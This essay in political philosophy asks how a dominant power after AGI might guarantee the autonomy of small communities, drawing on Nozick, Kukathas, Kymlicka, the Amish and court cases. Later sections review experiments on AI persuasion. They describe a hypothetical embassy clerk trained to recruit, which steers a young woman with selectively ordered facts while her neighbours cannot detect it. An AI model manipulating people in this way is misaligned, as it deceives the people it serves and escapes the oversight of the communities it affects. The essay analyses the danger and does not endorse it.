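Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning, but people might choose advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians do now. Many would also reject the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves if they found those conclusions alien.

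MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably seem very strange to most people, so they might refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to end up with exactly the same view. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

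This argument is fairly persuasive against exact agreement but weaker against rough agreement, which might be enough if the target is wider than MacAskill and Moorhouse think. A narrower target makes a single plan more attractive, but it also makes the plan riskier, because any one planner is less likely to have found the target.

### Trade between moral views, and how threats could undo it

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a world in which some people find the right values and bargain with the rest, which they call moral trade. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about reducing litter. Bob could start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world had improved. A minority that cared about digital minds could likewise offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well. This minority could be quite small,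 and MacAskill and Moorhouse consider fractions as low as one person in a million.

Trade works best when people want different things, or when the same resources can serve both sides. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members have both. But if two groups each want as much of the universe as possible for their own specific purposes, they may have little to trade. For example, two groups that worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist.

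Threats could destroy these gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob agrees, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that he and Alice had never met.

A few such threats could do a lot of damage, because many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and because creating suffering may take fewer resources than creating something good enough to make up for it. People with decent values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not confident that the parties would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

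Preventing extortion is probably the best argument for a strong central authority, since an authority that nobody could resist might forbid it. Small communities could also be threatened as a way to put pressure on someone else. If one faction cares about a religious settlement and another does not, the second could threaten the settlement to extract concessions from the first. The settlers would have no part in the quarrel and nothing to offer either side.

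Their poverty also matters for ordinary trade, because a community with no resources to spare can't pay a majority to leave it alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that majority rule could let a majority ban activities it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. The experimenters could easily lose such a vote, so they would need rights that the majority could not vote away.

### How many people should hold power?

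If moral trade is possible, it matters how many different people can take part. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate the best number of *powerholders*, the people who collectively shape the future. It assumes that powerholders differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people alive today, and that doubling the resources put to the best use would double the value.

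The post's simplest model has three kinds of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal. *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or pristine empty space. *Easygoers* want a pleasant life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. In an auction of space's resources, the easygoers bid for the nearby ones, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

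Suppose each of *N* powerholders has an independent chance *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival. The expected share is then

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

The bracketed term is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival. When *N* is small, that chance is close to zero, and each extra person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. When *N* is large, the term is close to 1, and adding people makes almost no difference. The number of powerholders matters only because they trade. If they divided the resources equally and never traded, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be *p* for any *N*.

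Forethought then adds *destroyers*, who would ruin everything if they could. A single destroyer among the powerholders reduces the value of the future to zero. If each powerholder has a chance *d* of being one, the bracket becomes (1 − *d*)<sup>*N*</sup> − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The table shows the results if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, first without destroyers and then with one destroyer per 100,000 people.

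| Powerholders | Expected share, no destroyers | Expected share, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Nobody knows the real rates, so Forethought multiplies rough guesses about how many people are strongly committed to doing good, reflect in the right way, and start from the right intuitions. The estimates range from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. If rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, expected value rises with each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders, up to about 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, which lowers the best number of powerholders to about 10<sup>4</sup>. But it thinks a single actor probably could not destroy that much, so it gives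 this part of the model less weight.

A separate argument concerns *moral public goods*, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* defines as things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose everyone values a unit spent on such a good at only a fraction *m* of a unit spent on themselves. Nobody will pay for it alone. But if *N* people agree to contribute one unit each, each person gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* is at least 1/*m*. Forethought guesses that *m* could be as low as one in a million, so this argument also supports having up to about a million powerholders.

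Powerholders might also improve one another's thinking. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, whereas equals can argue back, and having ten to a hundred of them provides most of this benefit. Rare value systems could gain supporters who develop them and persuade others. Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 powerholders, because a group that large would probably include someone willing to have AI systems examine every known value system and invent millions more.

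Together, these models suggest that the best number of powerholders is between 10<sup>4</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup>. The paper argues that the true optimum is higher, partly because the models ignore three problems with extreme concentration of power: it is unfair, it often results from illegitimate acts such as coups, and it tends to select bad people. More diversity would probably also help if the correct moral view has diminishing returns to resources. Finally, real powerholders would usually resemble one another more than random people do, especially if a few colleagues had seized power together, so a given number of them would provide less diversity than the models assume.

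Forethought acknowledges that the numbers are too uncertain to plan around. The more reliable finding is that the largest losses come from very small ruling groups. In these models, increasing the number of powerholders from ten to ten thousand matters far more than increasing it from a million to a billion.

### Institutions instead of a destination

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), think this literature focuses too much on outcomes and too little on institutions. They argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to manage even a future with transformative AI and settlements in space. They say Marx correctly noticed some harmful tendencies in early industrial capitalism but failed to foresee how markets, taxation and elections would counteract them. They suspect that people who predict permanent catastrophe from small errors are repeating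 his mistake.

Several of Goldstein and Salib's arguments answer points in the case for one plan. Two groups that both want the whole universe can still gain from trade, because specialisation lets them use it better. One might work on propulsion while the other works on computing, and both would reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carried those galaxies out of range. Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects errors. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, only to notice that things are going badly and remove those responsible. Correcting errors matters more if bad policies could otherwise last for centuries.

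They are sceptical of viatopia because it sets a threshold. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best possible outcome. The expected value would be 10%, much worse than a liberal society certain to be worth 45%, yet only the coup could produce a viatopia. This is a fair warning against treating the threshold as a target, although MacAskill doesn't recommend such a gamble in his essay.

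Goldstein and Salib have a stronger objection to the "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a long time deciding what to value before doing anything irreversible. Economic growth of 3% a year would make the economy roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, so preparing for changes that large before they happen would mean blocking ordinary growth. Such a pause might keep the world's options open while preventing communities from experimenting with different ways of life.

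Goldstein and Salib's vision of the future in *Liberalism Forever* has room for small communities. Some planets are fairly isolated and govern themselves with little outside input. Higher levels of government cover more people but demand less of them, and constitutional rights protect minorities from majorities. But this arrangement depends on no single institution dominating the rest. Goldstein and Salib point out that no entity has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious way for one to gain it if AGI is developed in liberal democracies. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent such dominance. If those safeguards fail, the paper offers small communities much less help.

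In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also reject a single destination for society. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They argue that much AI safety research tacitly assumes that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare this assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, because theorists can drop either one and build a different but consistent theory. They also think the evidence is against the assumption, because some disagreements persist however much education and information people have.

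Leibo and colleagues describe society as a patchwork quilt, stitched together by courts, customs and negotiation. These can work without shared values. A losing party may accept a ruling because it respects the court, or because the state will enforce it. For AI, they recommend systems that understand their local context, adapt as norms change, let communities shape the rules for the AI they use, and answer to many overlapping authorities instead of one. Under this approach, the political enclave could have AI that followed the enclave's own norms, within limits set by the wider society.

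They don't need to treat standards for facts as culturally contingent too. One can argue that the settlement should keep its customs without doubting whether its river is polluted. They also want institutions that stop any one patch from growing dominant enough to threaten the rest, but, like Goldstein and Salib, they say much less about what the other patches should do if one already has.

### What a community without power adds

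A world could satisfy Forethought's model without containing any protected communities. A hundred thousand very different powerholders could trade, fund public goods and argue about ethics while their machines dug up a small community's valley. Forethought briefly considers whether people without power could champion rare values, but doubts it. They might lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, depend too much on powerholders' goodwill to argue for them, or not be taken seriously.

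A guarantee could remove some of these obstacles. If the political enclave governed itself by right and had its own secure supply of computing power, it could develop and publish its criticisms without fear. It might still fail to find an audience, but a small ruling group surrounded by flatterers would have at least one source of honest criticism, which a merely tolerated community could not provide. The dominant power therefore has its own reason to want the guarantee to be secure.

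A superintelligence may not make such a community unnecessary. A ruler could ask it to construct the best case for every way of life, including the settlement's, but only a ruler who wanted to hear the answer would do so, and Forethought guesses that such people could be as rare as one in 10,000. Reasoning may also be a poor substitute for experience. Goldstein and Salib cite Friedrich Hayek's view that some economic information doesn't exist until people face real prices and make real choices. If the same is true of ways of life, nobody can fully know what the settlement would become without letting it continue. A simulation detailed enough to find out might have to contain people living in it, whose interests the ruler would also have to consider.

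A community without much power also avoids the main risk in Forethought's model. The settlement can't become a destroyer because it has no means of destroying the universe, and the same is probably true of the enclave. But the minds that the experimenters create might become very powerful, so the model gives a dominant power some reason to watch them.

The arguments from rare altruists, moral trade, public goods and democratic error correction therefore mainly support spreading power at the centre. They help the settlement only if some powerholder happens to care about it. Mill's point about differences between people applies directly to the settlement, as does the value of evidence from lives that people have lived. Berlin's argument for plural goods supports a variety of communities, though not necessarily self-governing ones. The need for honest critics supports self-government by right,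 but mostly for communities that have something to say about the plan.

The arguments for one plan are mainly arguments against dividing the universe between rival powers. Even if very few possible futures come close to the best one, leaving one valley out of the plan would give up only a negligible share of the resources that the best future could use. The political enclave and the experimenters are harder cases, because the enclave might persuade others to abandon the plan and the experimenters might create a rival to the power carrying it out.

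## A common framework for many communities, and the right to leave them

Even if a dominant power left room for the valley, the enclave and the laboratories, someone would have to settle disputes between them and decide what happens to members who want to leave. A *common framework* is a minimal set of rules, enforced by one authority, under which many different communities coexist. Most versions include a *right to leave*, meaning a member's protected ability to quit a community and live elsewhere. This right is meant to make it unnecessary to police how a community treats those who stay, since unhappy members can go. But some members can't leave, and if leaving becomes easy and attractive enough, the community may soon lose all its members.

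### Worlds that anyone can leave

The best-known framework comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick admits that such a state may seem "pale and unexciting", but in the last part of the book he tries to show that it could inspire people.

The argument begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine a different world and move there freely. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader calls the worlds that would keep their inhabitants *stable*, meaning that no inhabitant can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would be stable too. A world with you as king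 and everyone else as your servants would not be stable, because the servants would leave for worlds they prefer.

In his preface, Nozick connects this model to the *core* of an economy, an idea from mathematical economics. An outcome is in the core if no group of people could all do better by breaking away with their own resources. The threat of leaving therefore protects even those who never leave, because a world can keep people only if it treats them at least as well as they could expect to be treated elsewhere.

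In the model, you may not specify what the inhabitants want, because you could then make any world stable by filling it with people who adore it.

In the real world, associations take the place of imagined worlds. People differ, so they will need many associations, which form, compete for members and fail within the framework. Its central authority mainly stops communities from invading one another or seizing people and property. Internally, communities can be as strict as their members will tolerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes three attitudes that Nozick expected utopians to take to this arrangement. Existential utopians want their own community and don't mind what others do. Missionaries want to convert everybody, but only by persuasion, while imperialists would use force.

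Critics complain that the framework isn't neutral, because it frustrates the imperialists. Bader replies that they can still live by their own principles among themselves, and lose only the power to impose those principles on others. This is a good reply for an ordinary imperialist community, but a dominant power with one plan for everybody would be an imperialist that also ran the framework.

### When leaving has a price

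Bader's main worry is that real people face costs that Nozick's imaginary ones do not. Suppose *C* is what it would cost a member to leave, in money, lost friends and effort. The member stays as long as

*V*<sub>here</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>elsewhere</sub> − *C*

where the two *V*s are how good the member thinks life is here and elsewhere. When *C* is zero, people who stay must think that they have the best life on offer. When *C* is large, all we learn is that life elsewhere doesn't look better by more than *C*, which may be true of a miserable place.

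People can also stay because someone forces them to, because they are wrong about the alternatives, or because they never get round to leaving. Ten families might each be willing to leave if the other nine came too, yet all stay because nobody organises the move. Bader therefore thinks that a state that did more than Nozick's minimum, for example by making it cheaper to move, might come closer to Nozick's ideal. Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, is far more sympathetic to the framework but also says it does not fully account for the costs of moving.

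A more disturbing problem is that the test of stability depends only on what people want now. A community passes even if it brainwashed its members into contentment, forced them to join and they came to like it, or killed everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids all this, but he wanted the argument about utopia to work without that theory, and Bader shows that it doesn't. The two parts of the book also conflict over contracts. If a woman signs an agreement to stay for ten years and changes her mind after two, Nozick's theory of rights lets the community hold her to it, while the argument about utopia requires that she be free to leave.

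If the experimenters design new minds, they could design them never to want to leave, which Nozick's restriction forbids. Those minds would pass any test based only on whether members wish to stay. A right to leave protects such minds only if it comes with some limit on how their makers may shape what they want.

### The Archipelago and its government

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, lists the jobs of the framework's authority more specifically. Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals unknown islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, lesbian separatists found another, and people who want to lose weight found one that bans leaving open boxes of donuts around.

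UniGov, a united government, has an army whose main job is to stop invasions. UniGov also stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for instance with carbon emissions, and prevents what Alexander calls "memetic contamination". Each community decides how much outside information it wants, and nobody may broadcast more to it. If a community doesn't want televisions, no one else can bring them in.

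UniGov's most important duty is to children. A girl raised in the Christian colony who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. UniGov destroys any colony that tries to stop her. Since a child may not know that leaving is possible, every child must take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach the nearest embassy. Anyone with nowhere particular to go can move to the capital, and people who like none of the existing communities can gather supporters and start a new one.

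These duties conflict. A colony may keep out any idea it likes, but an outsider still comes in to teach its children about the ideas it has kept out. Alexander accepts this deliberately, because a right to leave is of no use to someone who has never heard of it. But the class also gives UniGov access to every family on the islands, and if UniGov wanted to empty the Christian colony, it would start by changing the syllabus. UniGov is effectively a dominant power. Alexander's story relies on a disinterested wizard and on residents who are proud of their government, and nothing in it would stop UniGov from giving itself more duties.

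Alexander also doubts that people would use the right to leave much. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and they often threaten to move to Canada, but very few move anywhere for political reasons. Property, jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. The people who do leave their countries tend to be refugees with nothing to lose or rich people who can live anywhere. Alexander concludes that the Archipelago is a useful ideal to move towards and not a practical plan.

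### Is the right to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks much less of the central authority. In *The liberal archipelago* (2003), he makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society. He compares the society to a sea and its associations to islands. The society is liberal because people can form associations and move between them, even if life in some of them is thoroughly illiberal.

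Norton (2003), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts Kukathas with most liberals, who tend to value toleration because it helps people choose their own lives, and so stop tolerating a group that prevents its members from choosing. Kukathas bases toleration on conscience, because acting against one's conscience is agonising, and people can have a conscience without ever having examined their beliefs. His example is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village but has a family, friends, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that being shielded from challenges to his beliefs may be more in the fisherman's interest than facing them.

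Most liberals agree that members must be free to leave, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking this is enough. Norton, who is sympathetic, replies that in a modern Western country members can't really leave unless they have an education and some way to make a living outside. Without these, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Kukathas quotes this phrase and tries to answer it by pointing to how often states have made things worse by intervening. Norton thinks that record calls for caution but does not rule out every intervention.

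The fisherman is a well-chosen example because he is content. The argument is harder to accept for his neighbour, who isn't.

### Children

Wisconsin once required children to attend school until the age of 16. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one conservative Amish Mennonite, took their 14- and 15-year-old children out of school after the eighth grade, and a court fined each father five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers on religious freedom grounds. An expert witness had testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community. The Court also thought young people who left the Amish would cope, because they had learned practical skills and the habit of hard work.

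Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had told the trial court what she wanted. Douglas wrote that a child might wish to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that the parents' decision could close off that life for good.

The witness believed that the two disputed years of school would destroy the community's future, while Douglas believed that missing them could harm a child's. Nozick saw the problem too. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* quotes his view that someone must make sure children learn about "the range of alternatives in the world", and adds that he left open how to do it.

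Better technology could make this conflict less severe. If someone who left at 20 could quickly make up the missing schooling with a good AI tutor, the parents' decision would limit their options much less. The religious settlement could then teach its children as it pleased, up to a point, if the dominant power guaranteed the tutor and somewhere to live to anyone who left. This would not help a child who didn't know about the offer, or one whom the settlement had taught that accepting it meant damnation.

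### Women and members who want to stay

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 rule granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the pueblo but could not vote there or inherit her home, and they had no right to remain if she died. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the tribe. The Court regarded a tribe's power to define its own membership as central to its existence as a political community.

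A right to leave did not solve Martinez's problem, because she wanted to stay and wanted her children to be able to stay too. The right also doesn't make such a rule harmless for younger women who are still deciding whom to marry. In *Culture Constrains*, Halley discusses a tribal rule that rewards marriage within the tribe, and points out that a woman remains free to marry out, but only by choosing punishment over reward.

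Halley joined a debate that the philosopher Susan Moller Okin began with *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). Okin argued that special rights for minority groups often strengthen the men who run them, since much of the control over women happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. In a later article on the right to leave, she argued that girls in patriarchal groups often get less education than boys, marry younger and learn from childhood that their place is to obey, so the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Okin wanted women, particularly younger ones, to have a voice when a state negotiates with a minority, because the elders who usually negotiate have interests of their own.

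This advice matters for any guarantee, because a dominant power that negotiates only with the valley's council may guarantee the council's power over everyone else. But if the dominant power can rewrite the membership rules whenever it finds them unfair, the valley no longer decides who belongs to it. The Court in *Martinez* left that decision to the pueblo, and Martinez's children were still denied membership.

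### Members who own nothing

The Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, hold all property in common. A Manitoba colony expelled some members, who had worked there for years, for joining another church. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), they asked for a share of the colony's assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed to the colony's rules, under which they owned nothing. One judge dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes the freedom to change religion.

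In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the philosopher Brian Barry distinguishes three kinds of loss that people can face when they leave a group. Someone who leaves a church loses its sacraments, and no government can change that. Old friends may also break off contact, which is their right. But if the group takes away a leaver's livelihood, a state can reasonably prevent that loss or compensate for it.

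But if a small colony has to compensate members who leave, a few departures could bankrupt it. A dominant power could pay instead, at almost no cost to itself. If 90 people in the settlement reached adulthood each year and 15% of them left, the power would need to support about 14 new leavers a year. The harder problem is how much to pay them. Too little would leave people trapped, but offering a fortune to every 18-year-old who leaves would amount to buying the community's members away from it.

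### Protecting a group from outsiders and from its own leaders

The philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claim that a group can make, and most of this debate now uses his distinction. Kukathas (1997), in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, sets it out before criticising Kymlicka's wider theory. An *external protection* is a claim against the larger society, which shields the group from the effects of outsiders' decisions. An *internal restriction* is a claim against the group's own members, which lets the group suppress dissent. Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept external protections where these make relations between groups fairer, and reject internal restrictions that stop members from questioning tradition.

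External protections are necessary because a state can ruin a minority without violating anyone's individual rights. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, describes three methods: settling outsiders in the minority's territory, redrawing the boundaries or reducing the powers of the local government it controls, and choosing the official language. For example, a dominant power could move 50,000 newcomers into a valley of 3,000 people and give them all the vote. The original residents would lose control of their council at the next election, even though they had kept all their civil rights.

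The settlement would therefore want to limit who could move in and buy land. But then a young man who needs money to leave and start again couldn't sell his field to the highest bidder if that bidder was an outsider. An external protection for the settlement would thus also be close to an internal restriction on him. Halley finds a similar overlap in schooling. Kymlicka objects when a sect takes its children out of school so that they won't be tempted to leave the community, but Halley replies that cultural preservation in general works by shaping children.

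In the 1997 article, Kukathas replies that Kymlicka's categories are too rigid. Kymlicka gives self-government to national minorities whom a larger state absorbed, and weaker rights to immigrants, partly because immigrants chose to come. But refugees and the children of migrants did not choose their position any more than children born into a national minority did. Kukathas's more basic reply, in *The Liberal Archipelago*, is that liberals should not make a group's survival depend on how much it values individual choice. He would give groups no special rights but would leave them great authority over their own affairs.

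Kymlicka's argument is stronger where one party is far more powerful than the others. A community with no special protection may do well enough among communities of similar size. But if its only protection is freedom of association, a dominant power can use that same freedom to buy every farm that comes up for sale. Kukathas's criticism is more convincing on internal restrictions, because a dominant power that is allowed to remove every restriction it thinks illiberal can remake the community to resemble itself.

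### How the Amish have lasted

Small communities sometimes survive next to a much richer society even when their young people are free to come and go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick used Israel's kibbutzim, which shared property and income, to estimate in the 1970s how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonable alternative. About 6% of adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz. Many kibbutzim gave up full equality after a financial crisis in the 1980s. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that the members most likely to leave were those who could earn the most elsewhere.

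The Amish have done much better. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that their North American population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, a rate that doubles it roughly every 21 years. They gain very few converts. They grow because they have large families and about 85% of their children, or somewhat more, join the church as adults.

If each couple raises *f* children and a fraction *r* of them stay and raise families of their own, each generation is *rf*/2 times the size of the one before. With six children per couple and 85% staying, that is 2.55. With two children and the same share staying, it is 0.85, and a settlement of 3,000 would fall to about 1,570 in four generations. A community where couples raise six children can keep its size even if almost two thirds of them leave, but one where couples raise two will shrink if any leave.

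Several customs help keep young people in Amish communities. Children usually attend Amish schools until the eighth grade and speak a German dialect at home. Horse-drawn transport keeps families close together. Each church district decides which technologies to allow, usually based on how a device would affect family and community life. Stricter Amish groups tend to keep more of their children than more permissive ones.

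Many Amish work for outsiders or sell to them, and in the largest settlements most households no longer live mainly by farming. Teenagers often have a period of greater freedom before they decide whether to be baptized. The church formally shuns people who leave after baptism, but not those who leave before it. So it makes leaving easiest at the age when people decide whether to join, and harder once they have promised to stay.

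It is hard to tell how much of this loyalty reflects contentment. Even before baptism, members face a large *C* because they have only eight years of schooling and would leave behind nearly everyone they know. Advanced AI might reduce *C* through tutoring and income support while making life outside far more attractive. If that cut the share who stay from 85% to 30%, the community would shrink even with six children per family, since each generation would be 0.9 times the size of the last.

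A successful community would also need room to grow. At the Amish rate of growth, 3,000 settlers would become about 19,500 in two generations. The Amish respond to growth by founding new settlements, and now live in more than 30 US states. If a guarantee covered only one valley, most of the settlers' grandchildren would have to live outside it.

### Missionaries that never tire

Nozick's framework allows missionaries to say whatever they like, because they don't use force. That rule was reasonable when missionaries were people with limited time and ordinary powers of persuasion. Several large experiments have since measured how well AI systems persuade.

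*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Under the settings optimised for persuasion, agreement shifted by an average of about 16 points relative to a control group, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Where participants were surveyed again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

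Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, and using a larger model also helped relatively little. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and instructing it to pack its replies with facts and evidence also helped a lot. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the right training, a small open model could be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so communities other than the dominant power could also have a model that is excellent at winning converts.

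Views that matter more to people seem harder to change, but conversations with AI can still change them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before real elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. After three rounds of discussion with a model, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

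None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could persuade someone to leave their religion and family. Most participants were paid volunteers who had one or two short conversations, and people who report a change of opinion on a slider may not change how they live. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the best, and a young settler with a smuggled phone could talk to a chatbot every night for a year. The experiments give reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not show how large it is.

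### Walls that work in both directions

A community that fears persuasion can try to shut it out. Hanson, in *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall*, compares a utopia to a human quarter in a vast city of aliens. The *garden* is the community's own rich and particular life inside the quarter. The *world* is outside, where much larger powers try to coordinate. The *wall* between them is more a set of rules for dealing with strangers than a barrier. The quarter is too small to support itself, so it has to trade with aliens it doesn't understand and shouldn't simply trust. Hanson suggests that very different gardens might use similar walls. One example is paying for results, which lets a buyer get help from experts without being able to judge their methods. The settlement could pay an outside clinic only for patients who recover.

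Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, builds on Hanson to describe what might happen to cultures after AGI. The paper describes four possible futures, which combine high or low *cultural integrity* with high or low *permeability*. Cultural integrity is how well a community passes on its way of life to children and newcomers, and permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

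| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Enclosure: every community keeps its culture, and nobody can get out | Many distinct cultures, with free movement and learning between them |
| **Low integrity** | Collapse: communities lose their identity, and no outside influence revives them | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye wants the future at the top right. A subsection by Aaron Aggarwal describes the difficulty, which he calls the *symmetry problem*. The obvious defence against takeover is to close borders and filter information, but these measures also trap members, silence dissent and keep out ideas that might have improved the community. Reopening the borders lets the invading culture back in. Communities might also close up one by one without anyone ordering it, because those that stayed open dissolved.

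This classification covers possible outcomes, without data on how likely each one is. The top right outcome seems possible, since the Amish combine strong traditions with a good deal of outside contact. But they have maintained those traditions against advertisers, employers and neighbours, not against a system built to win them over. Ramsahoye's proposals are also in tension with one another. They include free movement, voluntary cooperation and the containment of expansionist cultures, but Ramsahoye thinks those cultures may have to be excluded or even eliminated if persuasion turns out to be stronger than any defence. Eliminating cultures for being too persuasive would mean adopting the imperialists' methods.

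### Could protection be selective?

Aggarwal thinks the solution, if there is one, is to make defences selective, but considers it an open empirical question whether this is possible. AI might help because it can examine each message and request separately, whereas a closed border applies to everyone alike.

One option is to filter out falsehoods. This would probably remove some of the worst material, since persuasive training made Hackenburg's models less accurate, but it would leave most of the risk. In the conspiracy study, the model changed people's minds even though a fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of its claims to be true. It is also not obvious that anyone should stop a settler who has been persuaded to leave by true claims.

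Filtering by who started the conversation looks more promising. Outsiders could not send messages into the valley, but any adult there could ask a question and get an answer. This would keep Alexander's rule against unwanted broadcasts without binding every member to the elders' choice. An automated clerk at the embassy could answer in private and keep no record, whereas a human one might gossip about who had come in. The council would control what appeared in the school and the square, while each adult could decide what to ask in private. Children would still need someone to tell them that the embassy exists, so the argument over Alexander's class would continue. But a short, fixed text approved by both sides would be much less dangerous than a teacher who could adapt to each child.

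Whoever runs the filter has great power over what people think. If the council runs it, a dissenter's letters may never arrive, and if the dominant power runs it, the settlers hear only what that power allows. The enclave could build its own system and have its own engineers inspect the other side's. The settlement refuses to use AI, so it would have to rely on outsiders to build its system and inspect the other side's.

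The automated clerk has the same weakness. Suppose a young woman asks it what would happen if she left. An honest clerk would tell her about housing, schooling and how other leavers have fared, including those who regretted it, and then stop. A clerk that the power had trained to recruit could give her equally accurate facts in a different order, ask what she was unhappy about, and invite her to come back the next day. Her neighbours would see only that more people were leaving each year, and could not find out for themselves which kind of clerk they had.

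## When the dominant power may step in

A guarantee of autonomy without exceptions would protect a community that was breeding a plague or keeping slaves, and hardly anyone would want that. A dominant power might give three kinds of reason for overriding a community's autonomy: the community endangers outsiders, gravely harms people inside it, or is making a mistake that hurts only its own members.

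### A million communities and one catastrophe

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) makes the best-known argument about danger to outsiders. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, more than one person would have used one.

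According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is pushing the world towards this danger and warns against relying too much on governance.

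If Bostrom is right, a world of many self-governing communities looks risky. Suppose each of *N* communities has an independent chance *p* of building something catastrophic. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*Np*</sup>

If *p* is one in a million and there are a million communities, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, even though almost every community is harmless.

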